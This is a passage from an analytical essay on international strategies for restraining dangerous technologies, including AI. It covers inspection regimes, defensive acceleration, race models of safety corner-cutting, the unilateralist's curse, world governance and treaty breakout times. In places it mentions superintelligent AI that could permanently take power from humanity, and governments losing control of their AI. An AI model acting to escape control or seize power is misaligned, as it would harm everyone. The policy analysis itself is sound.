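Hughes's 2007 proposal relies mainly on licences and inspection. Hughes thought that voluntary codes for scientists and industry could buy some time, but that ultimately only an international agency with the power to verify compliance would be enough. The agency would set standards for storing specimens, keeping records and vetting laboratory staff. It would monitor the scientific literature for dangerous lines of research, and some papers would need approval from it or a national authority before publication. Automated systems would look for threats outside the laboratories. For instance, satellites might detect the heat from runaway nanomachines.

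Hughes found a partial precedent in trade law for the scheme's penalties, which go as far as military force. International agreements already require governments to stop domestic firms from violating foreign copyrights and patents, or face sanctions. Food safety has no comparable enforcement because the Codex Alimentarius, a set of standards from two United Nations agencies, is voluntary. States have therefore accepted enforceable duties to police their own firms, at least where powerful industries wanted them to, but few such industries would support laboratory inspections.

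Governments have been especially reluctant to admit inspectors. In the nuclear treaties of the early 1990s, neither the United States nor Russia would agree to inspections at any time and place. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors at all. Negotiators tried to add spot checks, but in 2001 the Bush administration rejected the plan to protect trade secrets and American research on biological defence. (Hughes writes that the United States withdrew from the convention, but it withdrew only from these negotiations.)

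Inspectors would also have trouble finding the right buildings. Hughes estimated that dangerous work in biology or nanotechnology could take place in facilities ten times harder to detect than a nuclear weapons plant. He thought the idea of a facility was "completely irrelevant" to AI. That judgement looks wrong today, since training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of specialised chips, as Barnett and Scher note. Inspectors could look for those chips, unless developers learn to train such systems with far fewer.

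Hughes expected open societies to be easier to monitor because their trade unions and campaign groups can investigate and raise the alarm. But he thought the main threats came from secret military programmes and from groups hiding in closed countries, so inspection would work best where the danger was smaller.

The agency's other task would be to fund protective measures. The American Bioshield programme, which began in 2004, offered billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments against biological weapons, but drug companies showed little interest because governments would be almost the only customers. Hughes wanted national and international funds for such work, financed partly by a tax on companies that profit from the dangerous technologies. He also wanted safety built into products from the start. He defended Monsanto's plan to sell sterile genetically modified seed, which environmentalists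 had condemned, because sterile crops cannot spread their genes to other plants.

### A shared project

If inspecting hundreds of laboratories is too difficult, states could agree to do the most dangerous work in only one place. They would jointly control its staff, its pace and the release of its results, and no member would need to hurry for fear that another was ahead. Having fewer decision-makers would also make a rash decision less likely. In the earlier example of a dangerous method that any of 20 laboratories could publish, leaving the decision to one laboratory would cut the chance of a mistake from 64 to 5 per cent.

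A single international project would have no rival to expose its mistakes, and anyone who took it over would control all work on the technology. Its members would also have to agree on who runs it and who benefits. Countries failed to agree in 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority to own the world's most dangerous nuclear plants and the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Scientists who return home from a shared project could also help their own governments start secret projects.

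Barnett and Scher describe a looser arrangement, in which the United States and China keep separate AI projects but open them to each other. Both countries would slowly make their systems more capable while checking that the other was not seeking a decisive advantage. This could remove much of the pressure to rush. But Barnett and Scher warn that it would still end badly if nobody knew how to align the systems, because both countries would face the same danger.

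### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants a less centralised form of careful development than Hughes does. He proposed it in a 2023 essay. The follow-up, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), defines it as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Developers would speed up defensive technologies more than those that help people do harm. Many independent groups would do the work, so that nobody gained control over everyone else.

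Defensive acceleration keeps the part of Bostrom's policy that speeds up defences and puts much less weight on delaying the dangers. This makes it attractive to people who like technology but distrust governments, and it can begin without a treaty. 80,000 Hours reported that Entrepreneur First, a company that helps launch technology start-ups, had created a programme inspired by the first essay. Some defences, such as software that resists hackers, should sell well. A start-up would find it harder to sell protection against a plague that has never occurred, as Bioshield's experience suggests, so public money would probably still be necessary.

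According to the news site Coinlive, Buterin proposed restraining AI by making its users, deployers and developers liable, and by creating a mechanism for a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware. He evidently does not expect faster defences to be enough against superintelligent AI, which he fears could destroy humanity or permanently take power away from it.

Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic. Defensive acceleration would work on its own only if defences arrived quickly and were effective against every weapon of mass destruction. They doubt that defences will meet this standard, particularly against biological weapons, which seem much easier to make than to defend against. Threats of retaliation cannot make up for missing defences, because they don't deter terrorists willing to die. Suppose there are five kinds of attack and an independent 90 per cent chance of finding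 an adequate defence against each. The chance of finding all five defences is then only 59 per cent.

This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but a weak one against building defences. Four good defences out of five would still prevent many disasters, and Barnett and Scher accept that the approach could avoid some risks. They also suggest combining it with strong controls on the supply of dangerous materials and equipment, which would require much more government involvement.

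### Telling protection from danger

Experts' poor record at foreseeing danger is a problem for all of these instruments. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. As Sandberg recounts, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber. If military censors could miss the importance of this work, a committee choosing between research proposals will miss some dangers too.

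But some dangers are easier to foresee. Sandberg notes that people could predict the destructive power of nuclear weapons long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. An experiment intended to make a virus more contagious is also an obvious risk. Dangers are also easier to predict when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, since people can learn from the early versions. They are hardest to predict when a technology has very many uses, so the policy suits virus research better than computing as a whole.

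Protective technologies can be dual-use. Nielsen gives the example of President Reagan's proposed missile shield. Many analysts feared that a United States safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first, or that the Soviet Union would do something rash in response. Even a vaccine could help an attacker who immunised his own side before releasing the disease. Bostrom's original list of protective technologies included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default. Bostrom also listed superintelligent AI, because he hoped it would speed up defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, although he thinks AI may prove essential for building defences.

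He is not sure the category is clear enough to be useful. For now, he advises having several independent groups regularly reassess whether a line of work lowers risk. That seems sensible, since most of the hard cases depend on who has the technology and what everyone else has at the time. For example, a missile shield that every country received on the same day would raise different fears from one that a single superpower built.

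The people in control may also serve private interests. Sandberg describes how Canada banned margarine for decades, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it, and how the entertainment industry got digital tape recorders restricted. Hughes reports complaints that the body behind the Codex consults companies far more than public health groups. A firm that already has a licence may welcome strict rules that keep out competitors. The risk of serving private interests is a better reason to be wary of bans and licences than of research grants, because a corrupt licensing authority can stop good work everywhere, while a funder who backs the wrong defence wastes money.

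### Cooperation, advantage or moratorium

A 2024 analysis, which Barnett and Scher list among the works most similar to their own, compares three strategies for AI. Under cooperative development, responsible companies work within national and international rules and try to spread protective AI systems widely before dangerous ones become common. The analysis calls this an evolved form of business as usual, but it is closer to careful development because it involves regulation and deliberate support for defences. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a small alliance races ahead, puts AI under close government control and uses its lead to contain everyone else. A global moratorium stops development above a certain level of ability until it is safe to continue.

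The comparison depends on two unknowns: how long it will be before AI can fully replace a human remote worker in any economically or scientifically important task, and how hard such a system will be to align, on a scale from 1 to 10. Present techniques are enough at levels 1 to 3, and experimental ones at levels 4 to 7. At levels 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new methods or is impossible. The table gives the strategy the analysis broadly favours in each case.

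| Difficulty of alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with more government involvement, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

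Cooperative development works well when there is plenty of time, because defences take time to spread through society. With less time, the pressure to race grows, and a government in the lead may act faster than a group of cooperating companies. But if alignment is very hard, winning the race is useless, since the winner cannot control the system either.

According to the analysis, governments could also switch from cooperative development to either of the other strategies, whereas an arms race is difficult to call off. A moratorium could lead to cooperative development, but if chips kept improving during the moratorium, AI might advance suddenly when it ended.

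These results are informed judgements, not measurements. The analysis gives no probabilities of catastrophe for the cases in the table, so a reader cannot tell whether one strategy is slightly safer than another or ten times safer. It also assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them, an assumption it describes as unrealistic. Someone who thinks strategic advantage would probably cause a war should rate it lower in every case. The table also does not account for how hard each strategy is to enact, although the analysis elsewhere ranks cooperative development as the easiest and a moratorium as the hardest.

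The bottom right-hand entry is also doubtful. More time helps if alignment requires new methods, but at the hardest level alignment may be impossible. If it is, continued development would still end in disaster, unless everyone decided to stop during the extra decades.

Governments also don't know which case they are in, and the case changes while they wait. A forecast of such AI in 2030 belonged in the middle column when the analysis appeared and now belongs in the left-hand one. By the time a government learns how hard alignment is, it may be too late for the cooperative strategy to work.

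## Why relinquishment and careful development both need other states

A government that wants to ban or slow a dangerous technology has to consider what other governments will do. If they keep developing it, that government may still suffer the disaster it was trying to prevent, and it may also fall behind them.

### Two states and one technology

Suppose, for illustration, that two states can each hold back from a technology or push ahead with it. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 8. If one pushes ahead alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both push ahead, their advantages cancel out and each gets 4.

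If the technology is harmless, each state does better by pushing, whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the other doesn't push, and 4 instead of 2 if the other does. So both push and get 4, although both would get 8 if neither pushed. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that if one or both states push, there is a chance r of a catastrophe worth −10 to each. A state that pushes alone has an expected payoff of 10(1 − r) − 10r, or 10 − 20r. This is more than 8 only if r is below 10 per cent.

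| What happens | Payoff if harmless | Payoff at 5% risk | Payoff at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| This state pushes alone | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Both push | 4 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Only the other state pushes | 2 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

At a 5 per cent risk the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, a state does best to hold back if the other holds back, but to push if the other pushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to catch a hare. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual pushing, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other will do so with a probability above (1 − r)/9r. This threshold is 63 per cent when the risk is 15 per cent, and 26 per cent when the risk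 is 30 per cent.

Beliefs about the risk therefore determine which game the states are playing. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent, and one government knows this but the other thinks it is 5 per cent. The second government pushes ahead, and the first does the same when it sees this. Even two governments that put the risk at 20 per cent could race if each suspects the other of putting it at 5. Evidence of danger has to convince both governments, and each has to know that the other is convinced.

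The 10 per cent threshold depends on the made-up payoffs. If the catastrophe were worth −100, a state pushing alone would gain only at risks below about 1.8 per cent. It also matters whether a second state pushing adds to the danger. If each state that pushed brought its own independent chance of catastrophe, and that chance were above 1 in 7, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival pushed.

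In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. They argue against the view that a powerful state, usually the United States, should hurry to build AGI before its rivals do. In 2024, an official American commission on relations with China recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for this purpose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume and revise them three times.

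| Payoffs to one state | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. The first revision is based partly on how a race affects safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Much of their work is testing for dangerous abilities, which achieves little if nobody is willing to stop when a system fails. Laws and institutions also need time to adjust, and better AI cannot speed them up indefinitely. Even if researchers learned to make AGI do what its owners intend, the owners could misuse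 it, and a state that feared losing might start a war.

After the second revision, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, but a state that races still does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so a nervous government would race. Only the last revision turns the game into a stag hunt, and it assumes that worthwhile cooperation is possible. They give reasons to think so, such as the agreements between the superpowers during the Cold War, but do not estimate how likely it is. Their conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest is therefore too strong, since two states that distrust each other enough would still race in the final version of the game.

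They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain its rival would race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic because racing gives a rival a reason to race, and a state can make a race less likely by holding back. Writing in 2025, they did not think a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models. Those signs could change quickly, but the argument about provoking a rival would still apply.

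### Cutting corners to finish first

States can also choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race in which precautions slow a competitor down. They designed the model for AI but think it applies to other technologies that greatly reward whoever finishes first.

The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losers' precautions make no difference to the outcome.

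A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Consider first the case where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

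s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and the enmity e are both 1, in a race between two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent. If the enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, while with five teams the chance of disaster is still 60 per cent.

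A high μ means skill matters more than recklessness. When μ is close to zero, the most reckless team wins, and in the only equilibrium no team takes precautions. The technology largely determines μ, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which skimping on safety brings little advantage.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second-best. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing just under 0.5, and would prefer an almost even chance of success to certain defeat. The leader can keep the runner-up from trying only by lowering its safety level to 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken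 is its lead divided by the enmity.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity always lowers the risk, and reducing the number of teams usually does too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, with μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

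The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Whether it is safer for teams to know every team's capability or only their own depends on the case. If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams run a 42 per cent risk when each knows both capabilities, compared with 56 per cent when each knows only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can destroy the trust that agreements require, even though the model seems to favor it. Unlike the teams in the model, real governments often don't know exactly how dangerous their choices are, and the two-state game shows why they need to share what they do know. They may do best to publish evidence of danger without disclosing how far ahead they are, although the evidence could often reveal their lead.

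In a variation on the model, one state's caution reduces the risk of disaster far more if its rival knows about it and responds. Take two teams, each knowing neither its own capability nor the other's, with μ and e at 1. In equilibrium the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If one team switches to complete safety and the other doesn't react, the careful team's chance of winning drops from 50 to 12.5 per cent, and the risk of disaster only falls to about 44 per cent. If the careful team instead commits itself publicly and the other believes it, the rival no longer needs to take as much risk to win. The rival then does best to raise its own safety to about 0.82, and the risk of disaster drops to about 12 per cent. The careful team also benefits, with a one in three chance of a safe success instead of one in four in the original equilibrium.

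So in this variation a credible promise is worth making even without an agreement. But it is hard to make the promise credible, because the rival knows that once it relaxes, the first team would gain by quietly cutting corners. The rival also gains more from the promise than the team that makes it, so each team would rather the other promised first.

### When everyone means well

In this model, teams that don't mind who wins take no risks. But harm can occur without rivalry. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. All twenty may be thinking only of the common good. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but one disagrees, goes ahead, and cools the whole planet.

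The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to states as well as laboratories. If 20 states each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is again 64 per cent.

Each state's chance of error depends on how bad the project is. If the project's true value is −1 and each state's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, each state has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four states and 97 per cent with twenty. This happens even if no state is biased, because the project goes ahead whenever the state with the most favourable estimate thinks it worthwhile.

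The physicist Joseph Rotblat may provide a real example. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an immensely powerful explosion. He resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he had come to believe that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether his disclosure was a mistake. They don't doubt that the landowner Thomas Austin made a mistake when he released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many others could have done before him but hadn't.

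The curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block something good. If a useful treaty needs 20 signatures and each state has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 64 per cent chance of failing. This makes it harder to use agreements to prevent unilateral action, since a rule that everyone must consent lets the most pessimistic state block them.

Requiring a few approvals avoids both extremes. If a project needed the support of two of the 20 states, the chance of a mistaken go-ahead would fall from 64 to 26 per cent. With three, it would be under 8 per cent. States could also correct for the problem without a vote. The winner of an auction has probably overestimated what the item is worth, so sensible bidders offer less than their estimate. Similarly, a state that thinks a project is worthwhile should ask what it would believe if it knew every other state disagreed.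 In one version of the model with two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

These corrections depend on the states being cautious and honest, and a state can always persuade itself that it knows something the others don't. On the other hand, the figure of 64 per cent is right only if the states err independently. If they all rely on the same scientists, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and 20 states may be little more dangerous than one.

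The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends those who act alone, noting that Bostrom and his two co-authors admit that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. This is a fair objection to applying that advice everywhere, since a good deal of progress came from people who ignored their colleagues' advice. The objection is weaker for catastrophic technologies. Nine unilateral acts that each bring a benefit of 1 outweigh a tenth that brings a loss of 5, but not one that brings a loss of 100.

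### How many states have to take part?

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group to cooperate, such as most voters or most countries. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place.

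Local strategies are usually the most practical. Raising $100 million is hard, but Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, considers it vastly easier than changing global politics. Majoritarian strategies can take decades and may still fail. They also work only if a single defector cannot cause a global catastrophe, which depends on the technology. In his view, speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, while slowing down a bad one is a difficult majoritarian strategy. Relinquishing a technology altogether tends to require a unanimous strategy, which he regards as impossible.

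This is too pessimistic about some bans. Unanimity requires agreement only among those able to do the work, and sometimes they are few. Suppose each capable state has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a ban in any year. With 20 such states, the ban has practically no chance of lasting 50 years. With three, it has a 22 per cent chance, which is still poor, but the delay could be valuable.

A ban can reduce risk even if some countries don't join. Suppose 20 countries experiment on dangerous viruses, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a disastrous leak. The total risk is about 2 per cent a year. If 15 of them stop, it falls to about 0.5 per cent. Each country that stops makes the world safer even if others continue, so relinquishment is partly a local strategy. It needs every country to take part when a single success is enough to cause disaster, for example if the first country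 to make a certain virus would publish the recipe. The American renunciation of germ weapons is closer to the first case, because it removed one possible source of accidents and copied designs although the Soviet programme continued.

A country can do some parts of careful development alone, but other parts need other states. To accelerate defences, it can pay for vaccines, waste-water screening or cheaper substitutes without anyone's permission, though it may spend too little because most of the benefit goes to foreigners. This spending can achieve only so much, because defences tend to be harder to build than the weapons they guard against. Yudkowsky observes, for example, that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests.

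Delaying a danger depends much more on other states. Suppose three countries would develop a dangerous method in 2040, 2042 and 2050. If the first country delays by ten years, the world gains only two years, because the second country develops the method first. If the first two countries each delay by ten years, the world gains ten. A single state can delay everyone only if it controls something they all need, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chip-printing machines.

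Armstrong and his co-authors show that how much a developer puts into safety during a race also depends on its rivals. A test that stops a dangerous project in one country does little good if the same project goes ahead in another. The shared laboratory works only if the countries able to compete with it join or stay out of the field.

Careful development needs less agreement than relinquishment at the start, and it brings some benefit however many states take part. But if a single reckless developer could destroy civilisation, careful development, like relinquishment, must eventually control every developer. Yudkowsky makes this point about machines whose abilities their builders deliberately cap. If these machines cannot stop others from building unlimited ones, they don't change the outcome. The same is true of a careful country that cannot restrain a careless one, unless its defences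 are good enough to survive the result.

### One power that imposes the rules

A state far enough ahead might not need anyone's agreement. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world a decisive strategic advantage. A state with such an advantage could forbid dangerous work everywhere else and do its own without rushing. This would turn a unanimous strategy into a local one, since only one team would need to succeed. But the technical task would be much harder. Yudkowsky notes that if the first powerful AI decides the future, somebody has to make it safe on the first try, before anyone builds one to a lower standard.

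The race model partly supports the idea. When capabilities are public, a leader can be safer as its lead grows, and a lead at least as large as the level of enmity, e, makes complete safety possible. But a government has to gain that lead first, probably by going faster and alarming its rivals. The greater the enmity, the larger the lead it needs to be equally safe.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning a race to AGI would bring such dominance. A very advanced system might overwhelm one many generations older, but perhaps not one a single generation behind. Large leads may be hard to get, because each further improvement costs more and followers can learn from the leader's products. A rival could also steal the leader's system. On a computer security scale from 1 to 5, observers in 2025 generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, while keeping out the best-equipped states requires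 level 5. If theft failed, a frightened rival could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

AI that rapidly improved itself might still produce a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid change would also make AI harder to control, and that a government that had lost control of its AI would not dominate anyone. They admit that none of this is conclusive, since security might improve and better training methods might let the leader widen its lead.

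Suppose a state has an even chance of finishing first, an even chance that finishing first brings dominance, and a 20 per cent chance that its project ends in disaster. If these are independent, its chance of safely dominating the world is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20 per cent. The state might still prefer that gamble to being dominated, but it should also compare the gamble with the chance of an agreement.

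A state that leads in a dangerous technology may be unwilling to do what dominance requires, such as threatening war against any country that builds a forbidden laboratory. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, but it did not use that lead to impose worldwide control, and the plan for an international authority failed. If a state is willing to dominate, the rest of the world has to trust it to give up that power later, or at least to use it well.

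States could also restrain each other with threats. Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues proposed in 2025 that each major power should be ready to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to achieve dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow AI for a while, but not permanently, because better chips and methods would gradually make large, visible data centres unnecessary. The policy could also lead to nuclear war if one side misread what was happening inside a rival's data centre. They are unsure whether states should try it, and much more confident about cooperation. Rivals could cooperate without limiting development, for example by jointly studying how to make AI safer or how to keep it away from terrorists. Neither side would be exposed by such work if the other later broke its word.

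### Policing, world governance and tyranny

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* lists four ways to make civilisation safer if some inventions would destroy it by default: restricting technological development, changing people's motives so that hardly anyone wants to cause destruction, introducing extremely effective policing, and establishing effective global governance. Bostrom sees only limited promise in the first two, although he favours delaying particular dangerous technologies. Policing and global governance would end the conditions that make the world vulnerable.

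Policing would have to be far better than anything that exists. If 8,000 people would destroy civilisation given the chance, a police force that stopped 99 per cent of them would miss 80. It would need to stop 99.99 per cent to miss fewer than one. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" that might be needed if dangerous weapons were easy to make. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would check whatever it flagged. He does not claim that the world should build this system now.

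Good policing inside most countries would not be enough, because a plotter could move to a country without it, and a government might itself be the plotter. Bostrom therefore also wants effective global governance. A world government could provide it, and perhaps so could a dominant state or a treaty organisation with strong powers. In the two-state game, an authority able to fine a state more than 2 points for pushing alone would make mutual restraint stable even for a harmless technology. Neither policing nor global governance would prevent an accident in work that the authority had approved.

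The obvious objection to a world authority is again that it could become tyrannical. Past tyrannies had neighbours that people could flee to and that sometimes defeated the tyrants, but a world authority would have none. If its tyranny lasted, that could itself be an existential catastrophe.

Suppose a world authority has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, or about 18 per cent over a century. If it removed an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over the century, the world would be worse off unless permanent tyranny is no more than about half as bad as extinction. If it removed a risk of 1 per cent a year, or about 63 per cent over the century, the authority would be worth having on almost any view. Nobody knows either risk, and people who disagree about Bostrom's remedy may simply be making different guesses about them.

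Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, argues that a global sovereign with modern technology and a conviction that it was saving mankind would threaten humanity more than separate nations do. Lerner, an American law professor, takes his title from the biblical story in which God gives people different languages to stop them from building a tower to heaven. He reads the story as a hint that division can be good for us. He thinks global governance is probably infeasible, encourages everyone to think alike, and makes officials less accountable than they are under national governments. He also dismisses the inference that global threats need global solutions as little more than a play on words.

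Some threats can be met without every state's cooperation. One country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, and separate efforts make success more likely. If five countries each built their own defence and each had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 99 per cent. A single joint project would need a 99 per cent chance of success to match that. But separate efforts increase the risk when a single failure is enough for disaster. If five countries each kept a deadly engineered virus and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of letting it escape, the chance of at least one escape would be 41 per cent.

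Lerner's point about accountability also has limits, because national governments answer to their own citizens, at least in democracies, but not to foreigners who would die in the same accident. It is still a good reason to give a world authority as little power as the danger allows. How much power it needs depends mainly on how many people could cause the disaster. If the dangerous work requires thousands of specialised chips or a uranium plant, the authority could inspect a few hundred buildings and leave everyone else alone, but it would have to inspect private homes if anyone could do the work in a kitchen.

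## What happens when one state defects

An agreement that every capable state has joined can still fail if one state breaks it in secret or leaves once the others have stopped work. How tempting this is depends on what a state gains before the others find out and what they can do to it afterwards.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a state gains g a year by cheating, until the others detect it after D years. From then on it loses l a year forever, because the others punish it or stop holding back too. Governments usually care less about the distant future than the present, so let each year count d times as much as the year before, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1.

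Valued today, the years of gain add up to g(1 − d^D)/(1 − d), and the endless loss that follows adds up to l × d^D/(1 − d). Both have the same denominator, so cheating pays if

g(1 − d^D) > l × d^D

In the two-state game with a harmless technology, a state that pushes ahead alone gains 2 points (g), and each state loses 4 points (l) if both push ahead. With these values and a d of 0.95, a state benefits from cheating only if it can keep the cheating secret for more than about 21 years. The table shows how this period changes with the assumptions.

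| Change to the example | Cheating pays if it stays secret for more than about |
|---|---|
| None | 21 years |
| The government is less patient (d = 0.9) | 10 years |
| The punishment ends after ten years | 11 years |
| There is an even chance that nobody punishes | 14 years |
| The yearly loss is 20 instead of 4 | 47 years |

A penalty five times as large only roughly doubles the period, because it comes so late that the government heavily discounts it. Doubt about whether anyone will punish defection at all greatly weakens deterrence.

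In practice, a state that cheats doesn't know when the others will catch it. If the chance of being caught is the same every year, cheating in the original example benefits the state only when that chance is below about 2.6 per cent. So even fairly weak inspection could deter a state that firmly expected to be punished once caught.

But the formula holds only if the other states can still punish the cheat once they catch it. They can't if the forbidden technology is decisive and the cheat has it working before it is caught. A state that can dominate everyone else militarily has no reason to fear sanctions, however severe, so the others have to stop the project before it succeeds.

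### The race against breakout

Breakout time is the time a defector needs from starting a forbidden programme to having a usable capability. With a decisive technology, restraint holds only if

detection time + response time < breakout time

Response here means either stopping the defecting state's project or preparing a defence that makes it harmless. If breakout takes 24 months, detection 9 and response 12, the other states have three months to spare. If detection takes five months longer, they are two months late.

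Whether the other states notice in time also depends on luck. With the same breakout and response times, they have 12 months to notice the project. If their chance of noticing it is 10 per cent each month, they have about a 72 per cent chance of noticing in time. If better equipment cuts breakout time to 18 months, they have only six months, and the probability drops to about 47 per cent.

The last stage of a breakout can be short. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, recounts how Iraq set up a factory for anthrax and botulinum toxin in 1988, using equipment from nominally civilian facilities such as vaccine plants. By the end of 1990, according to Iraqi statements, 25 missiles with germ warheads were ready for use. Iraq had already done years of research, so it took roughly two years to turn that knowledge into weapons.

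Under broad relinquishment, any activity in the field is suspicious, so other states should notice a defector sooner, and the defector has to start almost from nothing. But the other states also start without defences or trained people. Under careful development they can respond quickly, but the defector has skilled staff too and can hide forbidden work among permitted work, which was Joy's worry about verification. The table compares four arrangements using purely illustrative figures, in months.

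| Arrangement | Detection | Response | Breakout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with nothing in reserve | 6 | 36 | 30 | 12 months too late |
| Ban with a standby programme | 9 | 12 | 24 | 3 months to spare |
| Careful development with occasional inspections | 24 | 6 | 12 | 18 months too late |
| Careful development with resident inspectors | 4 | 6 | 12 | 2 months to spare |

With these figures, either strategy can fail, but the ban can be repaired by keeping people ready to respond, and careful development by keeping inspectors on site nearly all the time. Neither fix would last long if breakout got easier. If breakout time shrank by 10 per cent a year, the ban with a standby programme would fail within two years.

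A narrow ban may not need a special standby programme, because civilian industry can serve as one. Hughes points out that after the United States gave up germ weapons, its medical research grew into an industry that could help the country respond to an attack. A ban on all biotechnology would have prevented that growth.

A state can also defect openly, by giving notice and leaving. Finke proposes a notice period of four months for an agreement on AI, which is short compared with other treaties (the 28th percentile of 86 agreements). The short period is meant to let the signatories keep ahead of an outsider that starts building a data centre. It works less well if the departing signatory is the danger, because that state could prepare legally for years and then give notice, leaving the others four months to respond.

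More put this fear most bluntly in his reply to Joy for the Extropy Institute, where he wrote that "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament". He hoped Joy would not become a new Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. The charge is fair if a state gives up the only thing that could protect it, but weaker if the state has other ways to deter or survive an attack.

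### How much harm does one breach do?

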